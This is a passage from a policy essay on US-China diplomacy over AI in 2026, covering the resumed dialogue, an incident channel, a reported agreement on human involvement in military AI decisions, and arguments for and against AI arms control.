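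No further official talks on AI took place for more than two years, a gap that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called remarkable (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume talks. China's foreign ministry confirmed a few days later that the two governments would hold a dialogue, but described its purpose only in general terms (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", but neither account mentioned weapons.

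MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest in talks to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown software vulnerabilities. If they are right, the two governments resumed talks because of what an American company could build, and the company's refusals had little to do with their return.

Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a short text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The two governments agreed on a dialogue about the "risks and benefits" of AI, with another exchange in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. The quoted passages don't mention weapons or human control. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, but the Chinese version still says AI. In *U.S. and China agree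 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed four days later on 29 September, is separate from this dialogue and doesn't include China. It is a one-page voluntary pact between the White House and six American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but Gan notes in the paper on competing labs that it sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Neither account mentions a limit on military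 use. Amodei signed the accord while the Pentagon still classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The administration was therefore asking AI companies to police themselves while refusing to let them do so in military contracts.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

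If the agreement covers every military decision, a person has to take part in every drone strike, but if it covers only major operations, a general could order an offensive and leave thousands of separate strikes to machines. The word "involved" is also as vague as "human control". On the loosest reading, the agreement would require no change to Directive 3000.09 or to China's stated position.

Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. China's account said that the two countries should always keep AI under human control, a broader phrase that doesn't refer to military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The official who described the agreement runs the Treasury, which has no authority over weapons. Until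 a text or an order to the armed forces appears, the agreement is best treated as one official's summary of a conversation.

### Talks during the pressure

These talks took place while Washington was still pressing AI companies. Trump banned Anthropic in February, agreed to the dialogue with China in May, and signed Memorandum 11 in June. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, and late that night the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

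This sequence is only weak evidence against the claim that the pressure loosens rivals' limits. If Beijing had concluded that the US had abandoned restraint and that China had to do the same, it might have seen less point in discussing AI with Washington. But governments can talk and arm at the same time, as the Soviet Union did when it negotiated the ban on biological weapons. Suppose an observer thought there was a 30% chance that China had secretly loosened its limits, and that the chance of China joining the talks was 80% if it had and 90% if it hadn't. Seeing China join would lower the observer's estimate that it had loosened its limits only to about 28%.

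The talks are stronger evidence against the broader claim that the treatment of Anthropic destroys any chance of cooperation. Beijing was still willing to set up a channel with the government that had punished the company. It may have been willing because it feared what models like Mythos could do, and that fear could encourage limits on AI in cyber operations but not in drones.

### Would China exploit an agreement?

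Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give the fullest case against seeking any limits. They argue that China favours AI arms control for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies will make Americans obey a treaty while the Communist Party lets its own side ignore it. Second, it is behind in the best models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

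Dodge and Hochberg's second argument is that AI is poorly suited to arms control. Inspectors can count missiles and a treaty can cap their number, but a single model might do legal work, phishing and protein design in one day, and an inspector would see no change in any inventory. They also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record of breaking arms agreements. They want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent, and to move as fast as it can.

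Their most persuasive argument is about unequal enforcement. An American breach would probably reach the press, Congress or a court, as the Anthropic dispute did, while a Chinese breach might stay secret for years. A treaty that relied on each government to report on itself would therefore favour China. But the events of 2026 suggest that Washington is less tightly bound than this argument assumes. Much of its restraint on military AI comes from directives and contracts, which it has been able to change quickly. A ratified treaty would bind it more firmly, which may be one reason Beijing would want one.

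The argument about counting is stronger against limits on what AI can do than against limits on how it is used. A rule that a person must approve each strike doesn't depend on how many chips a country owns or what else its models can do. Compliance would still be hard to check, but inspectors would need to examine only weapons and how crews operate them, not office software.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also needs much of the monitoring they call impossible. They say computing power can't be inspected or capped, yet they want Washington to control where the chips go and who rents time on them. They admit that current enforcement has gaps, citing a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If governments became good enough at tracking chips to enforce export controls, they could use some of the same methods to check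 compliance with a pause like the one Gan models.

Export controls also wouldn't keep a human in charge of a Chinese drone. They might make the drone's software worse, and an army with unreliable software may supervise it more closely or accept more mistakes. Dodge and Hochberg's proposal could keep the United States ahead without keeping limits on military AI in place in either country.

Whether China would exploit an agreement depends on the limit. There is little to gain by cheating on limits on AI in nuclear launch. There is a real incentive to cheat on limits on drone swarms, so an unverified promise would put whichever side kept it at a disadvantage.

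### Measures that need less trust

Some supporters of talks don't want a bargain over limits either. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that officials exchange test methods and safety techniques, without making any step conditional on a concession. Each government would do what it thought sensible and tell the other about it. Neither could cheat, because neither would have promised anything. But this approach can't persuade a government to keep a limit that it would abandon if it thought its rival had abandoned the same limit.

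The incident channel would help most after an accident. If an American drone fired on a Chinese patrol boat because of a software fault, American officials could say so before Beijing prepared its response. Beijing might not believe them, since a government could blame software for an attack it had ordered. The channel also wouldn't limit autonomy, and it could make loosening limits on autonomy more tempting if commanders came to think that a phone call would contain the damage from any mistake.

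Regular meetings between officers would make such calls more credible. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that these dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until 2024. An AI forum could stop meeting just as easily in the kind of crisis it was created to handle.

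Publishing the rules for reviewing new weapons would bear more directly on limits. Each government could say who must approve an autonomous weapon, what tests it has to pass, and which software updates require a new review, since an update can turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one. An enemy would learn almost nothing from these rules about how to defeat a particular weapon, so publishing them largely avoids the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Publication wouldn't prove that officers follow the rules, but it would make it harder for a government to loosen them unnoticed. The United States already publishes some of this information in Directive 3000.09, so China would have to disclose more than it does now and might ask for something in return.

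Agreeing on wording would require even less of the two governments. An expert told *China Daily* that they should first agree on foundational principles, above all that humans remain responsible for life-and-death decisions. A principle of human responsibility alone would still allow machines to choose targets. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could state there whether a human must be involved in every use of force or only in major operations, and what that person has to do.
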